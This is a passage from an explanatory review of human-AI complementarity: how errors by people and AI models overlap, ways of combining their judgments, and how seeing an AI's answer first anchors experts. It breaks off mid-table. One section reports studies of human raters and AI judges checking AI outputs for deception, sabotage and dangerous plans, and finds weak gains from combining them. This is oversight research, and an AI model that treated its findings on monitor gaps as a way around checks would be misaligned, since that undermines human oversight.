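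The method assumes that once the true label is known, the person's answer is unrelated to the model's. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method can be overconfident when this is false. Suppose a model has extracted everything a scan can reveal and correctly gives a patient an 80% chance of being ill. A doctor who is right 80% of the time looks at the same scan and says the patient is ill. The method multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 and arrives at 94%. The right answer is still 80%, because the doctor has seen nothing that the model hasn't already used.

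This double counting gets worse as models improve, because a better model uses more of what the person can see. The multiplication can be correct if the person has separate evidence, such as the patient's history. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by varying how well calibrated the programs were. On the distorted images, where both judges saw the same picture, the best-calibrated program never gave the best combined predictions. They then paired a program that saw images of skin lesions with a simulated person who knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, and the best-calibrated program gave the best combination. A simulated person is a weak substitute for a dermatologist, but the experiment isolates the effect of separate evidence.

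The result mostly concerns the combined probabilities. Kerrigan's combination still made fewer errors than either judge on the distorted images, so a method can count evidence twice and still choose the right label more often than either judge alone. Double counting does more harm when a decision depends on the exact probability, such as whether the chance of illness is 80% or 94%.

### Predicting neuroscience results

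*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examines the same question for language models, on a task that depends on knowledge. It used 100 pairs of abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. In each pair, one abstract was real and the other had results changed by GPT-4, for example by turning a decrease into an increase. Each of 171 neuroscience experts judged three pairs, which gave 503 usable judgments. Three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model were also tested, and each chose the abstract whose text was more predictable to the model.

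The experts were right about 70% of the time overall, and 82% of the time when they were highly confident. The models did better on average, but they found different pairs difficult. The researchers combined the judges with this equation:

log odds of the first abstract = constant + β₁ × person's signed confidence + β₂ × model's signed confidence

Signed confidence is positive if the judge chose the first abstract and negative if the judge chose the second. For each pair of abstracts, the researchers fitted the two weights to the other pairs and then tested them on that pair. Adding a person improved every team of one, two or three models.

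When the researchers replaced every confidence rating with 1, adding a person no longer reliably helped. This follows from the arithmetic of voting when a team has one person and one better model. On the distorted images, however, ignoring confidence made no detectable difference to teams that included a person, although Steyvers and colleagues had found a clear benefit from using it with their own method.

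Yáñez and colleagues chose favorable conditions for their neuroscience study. They left out the harder comparisons in which experts had written the altered abstracts, because the models' lead over people was larger there. They also left out stronger models, since people might have nothing to add to a far better model. The study used Llama 2, which came out in 2023, so it shows that a somewhat weaker expert can help, but not that neuroscientists could still improve on the best current models.

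### Doctors and language models

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared doctors and language models on 2,133 written cases. The cases were short descriptions of patients that the Human Diagnosis Project supplies for doctors to diagnose. The doctors and models made more than 40,000 diagnoses in total, according to a summary on the science news service idw. The researchers simulated groups of different sizes by combining answers that doctors and models had given separately.

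Groups that combined doctors and AI models made more accurate diagnoses than single doctors, single models, groups of only doctors and groups of only models. Adding one model to a group of doctors improved accuracy, as did adding a doctor to a group of models. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the advantage was greatest for open-ended questions with many possible answers.

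On a yes/no question, two judges who are both wrong must give the same wrong answer. With hundreds of possible diagnoses, they will often give different wrong answers, so agreement between a doctor and a model is much stronger evidence that both are right. As in the image study, errors were less similar between doctors and models than between different models.

The study used written summaries, so the doctors couldn't examine the patients or ask them questions. Its models also predate the best current ones. The improvement in groups shows that the doctors' answers contained useful information, but a hospital would need to measure the overlap in errors again for its own doctors, patients and model.

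Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose such an audit. A hospital would record doctors' diagnoses before they see the model's answer, run the model on the same cases, and count the cases that both get wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the doctor alone is wrong in 8%, the model alone in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, so shared errors are 2.1 times as common as expected. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model when this ratio exceeds a set limit, such as 1.2.

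That limit could reject a useful pair. The error correlation in their example is only about 0.1, and the doctor is right in four fifths of the cases the model gets wrong. The ratio looks alarming because errors by both are rare. The ratio is also hard to estimate. They calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass the test in only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits. A hospital might do better to report how many of the model's errors its doctors would correct, and to look separately at the errors that cause serious harm.

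Amoei and colleagues also cite research on screening mammography in which lesions difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI. For those lesions, consulting both a radiologist and an AI protects the patient less than their overall error rates would suggest.

### Reoffending and patients who look alike to an algorithm

Combining predictors that make different errors doesn't always improve the predictions. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan et al., 2018) compared COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, with the predictions of online workers who had read short descriptions of defendants. The workers' predictions often differed from those of COMPAS, but Tan and colleagues found no way to use the differences to improve predictions significantly.

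Some of the disagreement was presumably noise. If one of two forecasters answers at random, they will often disagree and their errors will have a low correlation, but the random answers contain no information about the outcome. The workers also had only a few facts about each defendant and had never met any of them, so we can't tell from the study what a judge who had heard a defendant in court could add.

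*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), by Rohan Alur and colleagues, presents a test for whether an expert has such extra information. The analyst chooses a class of algorithms that could realistically be used for the task, then finds groups of cases that no algorithm in the class can usefully separate. If the expert's predictions still correlate with the outcomes within such a group, the expert is using something that those algorithms can't get from the data.

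For example, suppose an algorithm gives 200 patients the same 10% risk of serious illness, and no available algorithm can do better. A doctor is worried about 40 of them, and 12 of those turn out to be seriously ill, compared with 8 of the other 160. If the pattern continues in new patients, the hospital can raise the risk estimate to 30% for patients who worry the doctor and lower it to 5% for the rest. This reduces the Brier score from 0.09 to about 0.08. For groups of patients where the doctor's worries are unrelated to the outcome, the hospital keeps the algorithm's estimate.

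A companion paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), applies the idea to physicians' judgments of patients whose recorded data are identical. But if the test includes only simple algorithms, a doctor may seem to have private information when a better algorithm could have found the same pattern in the records.

### Checking what AI systems write and do

AI companies use human raters to check whether their models' answers are true and safe. Google DeepMind researchers studied the fact-checking part in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). They had people and an AI rate the accuracy of AI-written claims, and combined the ratings according to how confident the AI was. The combined ratings were more accurate than those of either the AI or the people alone. The researchers also gave the people AI help, and its effect depended on the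 type of help.

Researchers tried to repeat this success on a wider range of tasks in two 2026 studies. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions on general knowledge, long documents, science, facts and deception. More than 420 non-experts answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model released in 2025. On the 952 test questions used for combining answers, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the human raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

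The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Together with the two accuracies, this implies an error correlation of roughly 0.3, which isn't high. But the same figures imply that the model alone was right on about 28% of questions, so a rule that picked the human answer at random from the questions where only one of them was right would be wrong three times out of four. The best confidence rule raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish a change of that size from chance.

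On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. This mattered especially because people were most useful on some of those questions. They were better than the model at spotting emotional manipulation and everyday fraud, while the model was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent measurements. In July and August 2026, the researchers collected ratings on 3,957 items, which included conversations with possible lies, plans with dangerous steps, and factual and cultural questions. The AI judges were versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. For each item, the researchers took the most common answer of three people who had seen no AI output.

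| Outcome | Share of items |
|---|---|
| People and Sonnet both right | 49.8% |
| Only Sonnet right | 15.5% |
| Only the people right | 12.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items and the people on 62.5%. The error correlation between people and models was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Error correlation here is the ordinary correlation between two sets of answers, each marked right or wrong, and it measures much the same thing as kappa. Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or Sonnet would have been right on 78% of items.

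None of the methods the researchers tried came close to that. They tested 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure, adjustment and pair of judges. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better judge alone. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 68% for Gemini's stated confidence and only 64% for agreement among the human raters. Confidence was therefore informative, but not enough to find most of the errors that people could have corrected.

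The researchers also had a language model read each question and assign it to the person or the AI, using patterns from Xu's study. This did no better than the AI alone, so the patterns didn't carry over well to the new tasks. Nalisnick and colleagues identify a deeper problem with assigning whole cases. The system has to identify in advance the cases where the person is better, and it can't fully do this if the person relies on information the system doesn't have. Combining both answers avoids the need to identify those cases.

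The 12.7% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and models made mistakes, and excluded those on which a screening model scored above 70%. They dropped several tests of whether AI can catch harmful code or behavior because the model already scored around 95%, so even a perfect human partner could add only five points. The raters were paid members of the public, and specialists might correct different errors.

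### Different evidence or different reasoning

A difference in overlap seems unlikely to be the main reason combining worked in some of these studies and failed in others. People and image programs had a latent correlation of about 0.4, and combining them clearly helped. People and current models had an error correlation of 0.41 on the safety tasks, which is a different measure, and combining them gained nothing on average. The image programs gave informative probabilities for every label, and the researchers had thousands of similar cases to learn the weights from. The safety tasks were much more varied, and confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy.

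The overlap between people's errors and the models' errors varied among the safety tasks. People corrected relatively many of the models' errors on deception. On questions about bias and fairness, the models were more often right where people were wrong. An organization that checks AI outputs should therefore measure each kind of check separately, because a single average would hide both patterns.

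In most of these studies, people and models judged the same material. The people looking at distorted images had no information about them that the models lacked, and the neuroscientists read the same abstracts as Llama 2. Their errors must have differed largely because people and models reasoned differently and had different background knowledge. A weaker judge can therefore be useful just because it reasons differently, but this advantage may not last, since a better model could learn to see what people see in the same image.

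Private evidence is more durable. If a doctor has watched a patient struggle to breathe and the chart doesn't mention it, no model can recover that information from the chart. Studies that give the doctor and the model the same written case leave this knowledge out, so they may underestimate what doctors can add at the bedside. They can also overestimate it, because whoever wrote up the case for diagnosis has already decided which facts matter.

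## Experiments on showing people the model's answer first

A doctor who has watched a patient struggle to breathe can improve a forecast only if the forecast reflects what the doctor saw. Many workplaces show people the model's answer before they record their own, so the model influences the judgment they record. How much of their own information that judgment includes depends on how they respond to the model's answer.

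### A steady pull, copying and abandoned search

In the store example, the typical miss is 10 units for the model and 15 for the manager, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. The best combination of their forecasts has an error variance of 81.5. Suppose the manager now sees the model's forecast first, and always ends up halfway between it and the figure they would have given alone. The manager's error is then half the model's error plus half of what their own would have been:

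variance = ¼ × 100 + ¼ × 225 + ½ × 30 = 96.25

The manager's typical miss falls from 15 units to 9.8, slightly smaller than the model's. The covariance between the manager's errors and the model's rises from 30 to 65, and the correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.66.

The manager's forecast now looks much less independent, but no information has been lost. If the model forecasts 100 and the manager forecasts 110, the manager's own figure must have been 120. The store can undo the pull by doubling the manager's weight from 0.26 to 0.53, which brings the combined error variance back to 81.5. It can estimate the new weight from a record of forecasts the manager made after seeing the model's, without knowing the size of the pull. If it kept the old weight, the variance would be 86.1, and it would lose a quarter of the improvement.

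Suppose the manager copies the model's forecast in a random half of all weeks and ignores it in the rest. In the copied weeks the two forecasts are identical, so any weighted average of them has the model's error variance of 100. In the other weeks the combined forecast still has an error variance of 81.5. The overall error variance is therefore 90.8, and half of the improvement from combining is lost.

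| What the manager does | Typical miss | Error correlation with model | Best combined variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts alone | 15 | 0.20 | 81.5 |
| Moves halfway to the model every week | 9.8 | 0.66 | 81.5 |
| Copies the model in half the weeks | 12.7 | 0.51 | 90.8 |
| Copies the model every week | 10 | 1 | 100 |

A higher error correlation therefore doesn't always mean a greater loss. Copying the model's answer in half the weeks gives a lower correlation than moving halfway toward it every week, but causes a greater loss. The average move toward the model, which many experiments report, doesn't show which loss is greater either, because it is one half in both cases.

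A very strong pull also loses information in practice, because people's answers contain some random variation. Suppose the manager's final figure varies by about 2 units for reasons unrelated to sales. If the manager moves halfway to the model's answer, the best combination still has an error variance 17.4 lower than the model's. If the manager moves 90% of the way, the reduction is only 7.4, because the random variation hides most of what remains of their own view.

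Abandoned search is harder to repair than copying or a constant pull toward the model's answer. A manager who would normally phone a supplier may not bother after seeing a plausible forecast, so nobody learns the supplier's news. If the manager had copied the forecast, someone could at least ask what they had really thought. A forecast affected by a constant pull still contains the manager's information, though it is harder to see, while copying and abandoned search leave it out entirely.

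### Why a displayed answer changes a judgment

Anchoring happens when a number someone has seen pulls their later judgment toward it. Psychologists have found it even when the number is plainly irrelevant, but a model's forecast is usually relevant. Collins points out in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that many anchors are sensible starting points, such as the price of the house next door for someone making an offer on a similar one. In the store, a manager whose own forecast is final should move about three quarters of the way to the model's. Moving only halfway is too little, so it would be misleading to call it a bias toward the model.

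People may also put in less effort when a suggestion is already there. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 participants check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct any error they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors. All the participants saw suggestions, so the experiment shows what happens when disagreeing takes extra work, but not what people would have done without suggestions. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier research in which errors were more systematic when people corrected machine-made labels than when they labeled the material themselves.

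There is less evidence that seeing an answer first makes people search for less information. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, cite an experiment in which advice affected people's research less than it affected the judgments they formed from that research. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, found that people who received advice first were more likely to look for additional cues than people who had already made an estimate. A fluent answer from an AI system might discourage search more than the human advice used in that study, but seeing the model's answer first doesn't necessarily make people stop searching.

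Deference means accepting an answer because a source gave it, even when one's own knowledge provides no reason to believe it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested for deference in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so that participants who followed its answers could not be sensibly relying on an accurate tool.

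In the experiment that displayed the AI's answer automatically, people declined to answer 1% of the time, compared with 35% for people who had no AI. When people earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, those shown the AI's answer still declined only 7% of the time. In another experiment, where people could choose whether to ask the AI, access to it cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

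The experiments measured accuracy, confidence and willingness to answer, but not error correlation. They also compared having AI with not having it, and did not test whether it matters if people see the AI's answer before or after deciding. The result still matters for combining judgments, because when a person answers "I don't know", a formula can use the other source for that case. If the person copies the AI instead, the record shows two confident answers that agree, and a reader could easily take the agreement as extra support.

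### Seeing the AI before or after deciding

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, varied when 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars saw an AI's assessment. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis, then saw the assessment and could revise. The researchers judged the answers against the majority opinion of 10 to 13 radiologists who had examined the same images earlier.

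The radiologists' final diagnoses agreed with the AI on 91% of findings when they saw its answer first and 89% when they gave their own first, so seeing the AI first made disagreement about a fifth less common. The difference in agreement looks small partly because most findings were absent, and the radiologists and the AI usually agreed about those. When the AI marked a finding as present, radiologists who saw the AI's answer first also reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the others.

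The clearest evidence of anchoring comes from how the screen displayed the AI's results. Both groups eventually saw the AI's confidence in each finding, but a red triangle appeared only when it was at least 60%. Among radiologists who saw the AI's results at once, the share reporting a finding rose from 20% just below that level to 48% just above it. In the other group, it rose from 25% to 40%. The evidence in the X-rays probably differed little between 59% and 60% confidence, so much of the extra increase must have come from the triangle.

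The stronger agreement helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, the radiologists' accuracy was as follows:

| | AI seen at once | Provisional diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Across all findings, accuracy was 91% when people saw the AI's answer first and 90% when they answered first, while the AI alone reached 94%. Comparing only overall accuracy would therefore have hidden most of what changed.

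Fogliato and colleagues did not report the error correlation between the radiologists and the AI, but their figures on accuracy and agreement allow a rough estimate. If the AI was right on 94% of these more reliable findings, as it was overall, the error correlation was about 0.34 when the radiologists saw the AI's answer first and 0.25 when they decided first. With so few radiologists, that difference could easily be due to chance. The 0.25 should be close to the correlation for unaided diagnoses, because the radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments after seeing the AI's answers.

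The radiologists also agreed more with one another when they saw the AI first. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, was 0.55 in that group and 0.49 in the other. Here it measures agreement in diagnoses, not in errors. A hospital seeking a second opinion therefore has reason to check whether the second radiologist has already seen the same AI output.

Anchoring was weaker for findings that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged one, radiologists reported it in 67% of the AI-first judgments and 65% of the others, compared with 76% and 65% for less urgent findings. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing their results, so it needs testing again. Recording a provisional diagnosis didn't noticeably slow the radiologists, who averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups.

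The effect was much larger in an experiment with members of the public. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the answers of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose which of about ten listed ingredients had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave suggestions, a quarter of which the researchers made wrong. Some people worked without the AI, some saw its suggestion immediately, and others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. In these designs, people either gave an answer before seeing the AI's, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it.

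| | No AI | AI shown at once | Designs that encouraged thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| People right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Error correlation with the AI | −0.08 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Questions on which the person or the AI was right | 87% | 77% | 82% |

The paper gives the first two rows, and the last two are calculated from them and the AI's 75% accuracy. The final row shows the accuracy someone would reach by always knowing whether to trust the person or the AI. Showing people the AI's suggestion immediately made them more accurate but lowered this figure by ten percentage points. People without AI correctly answered about half of the questions the AI got wrong, while people who saw the wrong suggestion immediately got fewer than half as many of them right.

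The researchers planted the AI's mistakes, so the near-zero correlation without AI doesn't show how often people and real models fail together. The rise in the correlation is more informative, but the table pools all three designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of deciding first. The researchers found no significant differences among the designs, but the experiment may have been too small to detect any.

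Fogliato and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments on order, both with members of the public. In one, having people make a prediction before they saw the model's answer slightly improved overall accuracy. In the other, the order had no detectable effect on anchoring or accuracy.

None of these studies reports the error correlation between people and a model both when people answer first and when they see the model's answer first, so the figures calculated above are only a rough substitute. A direct test would need people's judgments of the same cases with and without the model's answers, along with those answers and the outcomes. It would also need to count how often people gave exactly the model's answer, since the correlation alone can't distinguish copying from consistently moving partway toward that answer.

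### When people push away from advice

Across five studies, Rader and colleagues found that people who received typical advice before judging gave fewer estimates close to it than people who judged first. Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes one of the studies, an online survey in which 605 people guessed the age of someone in a photograph. Half saw the advice before the photograph, and the rest guessed first and could revise their guess after seeing the advice. The advice was the median guess of a separate group, but participants were told it came from one other survey taker.

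People who saw the advice first trusted it less and tended to estimate a little above or below it. People who guessed first were reassured when the advice was close to their own figure, and often adopted it. They tended to ignore advice that was far from their figure.

A second experiment, with 1,232 people, also tested bad advice, such as an estimate of 20 or 60 for a 40-year-old man. People who saw the advice first stayed too close to it when it was bad and lost accuracy by moving away from it when it was good. Those who made their own estimate first were more accurate, but either order was better than no advice. The reported results cover confidence, search and accuracy, but not error correlation.

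A person who moves away from the model's forecast after seeing it could look usefully independent when they aren't. Suppose the model's typical miss is 10 units, and a store manager with no opinion about next week's sales moves its forecast up or down by 5 units at random. The manager's error variance is then 125, so their typical miss is about 11.2 units, and the correlation between their errors and the model's is 0.89. This correlation equals the ratio of the two typical misses, 10/11.2, so the manager's adjustments add only noise and the best weight for their forecast is zero. If the manager instead raised the forecast in weeks when they had noticed a competitor closing, the same 5-unit adjustments could contain useful information.

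### How far forecasters and pathologists moved

Abeliuk and colleagues measured how machine forecasts influenced people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that lasted about seven months. They randomly assigned volunteers to one of two versions of the platform. Both showed charts of past data, such as exchange rates, but only one added a forecast from a standard statistical model. The platform never asked people for a forecast before showing them the model's, so the researchers used the forecasts of people who had not seen it to estimate what the others would have forecast without it.

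On average, forecasters gave their own opinion a weight of 0.86 and the machine's forecast 0.14. In the store example, consistently giving the machine's forecast that weight would raise the error correlation only from 0.20 to 0.30. The small weight may have been reasonable, because the machine was often less accurate than the people. More skilled forecasters gave the machine's forecast more weight and were better at recognizing when it would help. Less skilled forecasters were more inclined to use it when it supported what they already believed.

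Forecasts also varied less between people when they saw the machine's forecast, with an average variance of 0.052 instead of 0.073. (The paper appears to swap the labels for the two groups where it reports these figures.) If everyone had moved 14% of the way toward the machine's forecast, the variance would have fallen to about 0.054. If 14% of people had copied the machine and the rest had ignored it, the variance would have been at least 0.063. The published figures fit the first explanation better, but this is weak evidence because the researchers estimated the weights partly from the same drop in variance. They did not measure error correlation, and nobody who saw the machine's forecast gave their own first, so the study can't show the effect of order.

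A more recent study found that pathologists gave AI advice much more weight. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer, their average reliance was 0.51. In an equation fitted to the second set of estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44.

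Half of the estimates in each round had a ten-second limit. Participants put a weight of 0.48 on the AI under time pressure and 0.41 without it. Experts with more years of experience relied on the AI less.

Both measures of reliance probably overstate the AI's influence. The 0-to-1 scale ignores the direction of a change. If an expert first says 40% and later says 50% while the AI says 30%, the expert has moved away from the AI but still gets a reliance score of 0.33. The fitted equation accounts for direction, but a second look at the same image would bring some estimates closer to the truth, and so to any reasonably accurate AI, even if the expert ignored the AI. A control group that estimated twice without AI would show how much of the movement came from the second look.

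Seeing the AI's answer reduced the experts' typical distance from the correct percentage from about 14 points to 12. But it didn't help them judge whether a sample passes the 25% level needed for a common type of DNA test. In 67 cases, an expert's estimate crossed that level to agree with the AI's, which corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38.

Rosbach and colleagues reported accuracy and reliance, not error correlation. Their data should be enough to calculate it, because they recorded each expert's unaided and aided estimates, the AI's estimate and the correct percentage. But the experts always worked alone first, so comparing the two rounds would mix the effect of the AI with the effect of practice. The data could also show whether the experts usually moved partway to the AI's estimate or copied it on some images and ignored it on others. Either pattern could produce an average reliance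 near one half.

### When many people see the same number

When several people see the same forecast, it can also make their errors more alike. The closest experiments are those in which members of a group see one another's estimates. They rely on an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

Suppose the truth is 90 and two people guess 80 and 120. Their squared errors average 500, and the variance of their guesses is 400. The mean of their guesses is 100, which has a squared error of 100. If each person moves halfway to the mean, the guesses become 90 and 110. Both people are now closer to the truth, and their squared errors average 200. The variance has also fallen, to 100, and the group's squared error is still 100 because the mean hasn't moved.

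Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested 144 students in Zurich. Groups of 12 answered six questions about geography and crime, making five estimates for each and earning money for accuracy. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing, depending on the question. Seeing other people's estimates greatly reduced the variety of answers and made people more confident, but didn't significantly improve the group's accuracy. The researchers measured diversity and accuracy, but not the correlation between pairs of people's errors.

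The narrower range can mislead anyone who judges uncertainty by how much people disagree. A government that consults 12 experts after they have seen one another's figures may find them close together and conclude that the answer is well established. But the true figure is more likely to lie near the edge of their range or outside it than if the experts had answered independently.

Becker and Brackbill replied in 2017 that social influence can make groups more accurate. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes experiments in which people answered questions, saw the answers of others in a network and revised their own. A control group also revised but saw nobody else's answers. Group averages improved when everyone was connected to the same number of people. When a few people had far more connections than the rest, the result depended on how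 accurate those few were. These experiments tested accuracy and did not measure how a person's errors correlate with a model's.

Revision improves the average when the people who are furthest from the truth move more than the others. In the two-person example, if the person who said 120 moves to 100 and the other stays at 80, the average becomes exactly 90. To explain the conflicting results, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They found that the effect depends on how people's initial estimates are distributed as well as on the shape of the network.

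A model whose forecast everyone sees is like a very well-connected member of a group. If the model is accurate, moving toward its forecast can greatly improve the group's. Suppose a store has four managers, and the errors of any two forecasters, including the model, have a correlation of 0.2. Before the managers see the model's forecast, the average of their forecasts has an error variance of 90. If all four move halfway to the model, the correlation between any two managers' errors rises to 0.53, but the variance of their average falls to 62.5. The best possible combination of their original forecasts and the model's would have a variance of 62.3.

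If a planner then averages the managers' figure with the model's, believing they are separate sources, the model gets three quarters of the weight instead of half, and the error variance rises to 73.1. This mistake is a form of correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent confirmation when they rest partly on the same evidence. The planner would avoid it by estimating the weights from forecasts that the managers made after seeing the model's.

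Research on human advisers offers more direct evidence that a shared number creates shared errors. *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) examined what happens when advice seekers put a figure of their own in the question. Someone asking how long a project will take might add, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?" Averaging their opinion with the adviser's was then less useful, because the figure gave both a common source of error. The five studies had 6,981 participants, according to the journal's newsletter (OBHDP, 2024). They did not involve AI or compare the two orders.

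Recording the person's judgment first prevents influence in both directions only if the adviser doesn't see it. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* that people who think independently before asking for advice are more likely to reveal their opinion when they ask. A doctor who includes a diagnosis in a question to a language model could sway the model's answer. A hospital that wants two separate judgments should save the doctor's diagnosis before showing the model's answer, and keep that diagnosis out of the model's input.

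## Who should do the combining: the person or a formula

A hospital that has saved a doctor's diagnosis and run its model on the same case can combine the two judgments in two ways. It can put both into a formula, such as a weighted average with weights estimated from past cases, or it can show the doctor the model's answer and let the doctor revise. A doctor who revises supplies one of the judgments and also decides how much weight each gets, usually without knowing how often the two sources have been wrong together.

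### The person as a source of data

Jack Sawyer argued for the formula in *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical* (1966). He pointed out that comparisons of experts with equations had mixed up collecting data with combining it. For example, a psychologist can interview and rate a job applicant, and an equation can then combine the rating with test scores. In the studies he reviewed, equations combined data better than people did, however the data had been collected, and they did best with both test scores and human ratings.

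Hillel Einhorn tested the idea on doctors in *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination* (1972). Pathologists rated nine features of biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then usually fatal, and also gave each slide an overall severity rating. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but an equation that combined the pathologists' ratings of the separate features did. Anyone who checked only the overall ratings would have wrongly concluded that the pathologists saw nothing useful in the slides.

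A formula needs past cases with known outcomes, and its weights are subject to the estimation errors behind the combination puzzle. People may also exaggerate their forecasts to influence the result. A store manager who knows that their forecast gets a quarter of the weight can raise the final figure by 5 units by adding 20 to their own.

### Radiologists with and without an AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how well professionals combine an AI's predictions with their own judgment. In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospital system. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It used only the X-ray, whereas radiologists normally also have the patient's history, including the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

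The researchers varied access to both the AI's probabilities and the history, which gave four conditions. They ran the experiment in three versions:

- 159 radiologists read 15 different patients in each condition, with the conditions in random order.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

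Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. Their main results cover two broad categories, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and center of the chest.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, which means that it gave a randomly chosen case with a finding a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without it 85% of the time. Showing radiologists the AI's probabilities shrank the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but it did not significantly improve their average accuracy. Showing them the patient's history reduced their average distance from the correct answer by 4%.

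The researchers also fitted a formula that combined the AI's probabilities with those radiologists had given without seeing the AI's. It reached an AUC of 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists. They fitted and scored the formula on the same data, but overfitting can explain little of the improvement because they fitted only three coefficients to thousands of readings. The radiologists' unaided judgments therefore contained information that the AI lacked, even though radiologists gained nothing on average from seeing the AI's answer.

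However, the correct answers came from other radiologists. If radiologists share habits of reading X-rays that the AI hasn't learned, some of the improvement could come from better predicting the other radiologists' opinions rather than better detecting disease.

### Too little weight and double counting

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists' assessments of the same patients with and without the AI, using this equation:

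log odds of the report with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds of the unaided report

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely its output is when the finding is present than when it is absent. A radiologist who combined this evidence correctly with their own view would give each a weight of 1, and would count only what the AI adds to what they have already seen. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence (b) and 0.88 for the radiologists' own view (d).

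The radiologists also failed to account for the overlap between the AI's information and their own. The version of the equation that fit best by a wide margin assumed that they treated the AI's output as independent evidence, although both assessments were based on the same X-ray.

Treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 50% chance, while the AI gives 30% for the same image. Because 30% is higher than 15%, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will raise their estimate to 71% if they give it full weight, or to 56% if they give it a weight of b = 0.26. But if the AI's probability is based on the same shadow, 30% may well be a reason to go below 50%.

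Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often this happened by sorting the unaided assessments according to the effect that neglecting the overlap should have:

| Predicted effect of neglecting the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in average distance from the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
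| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

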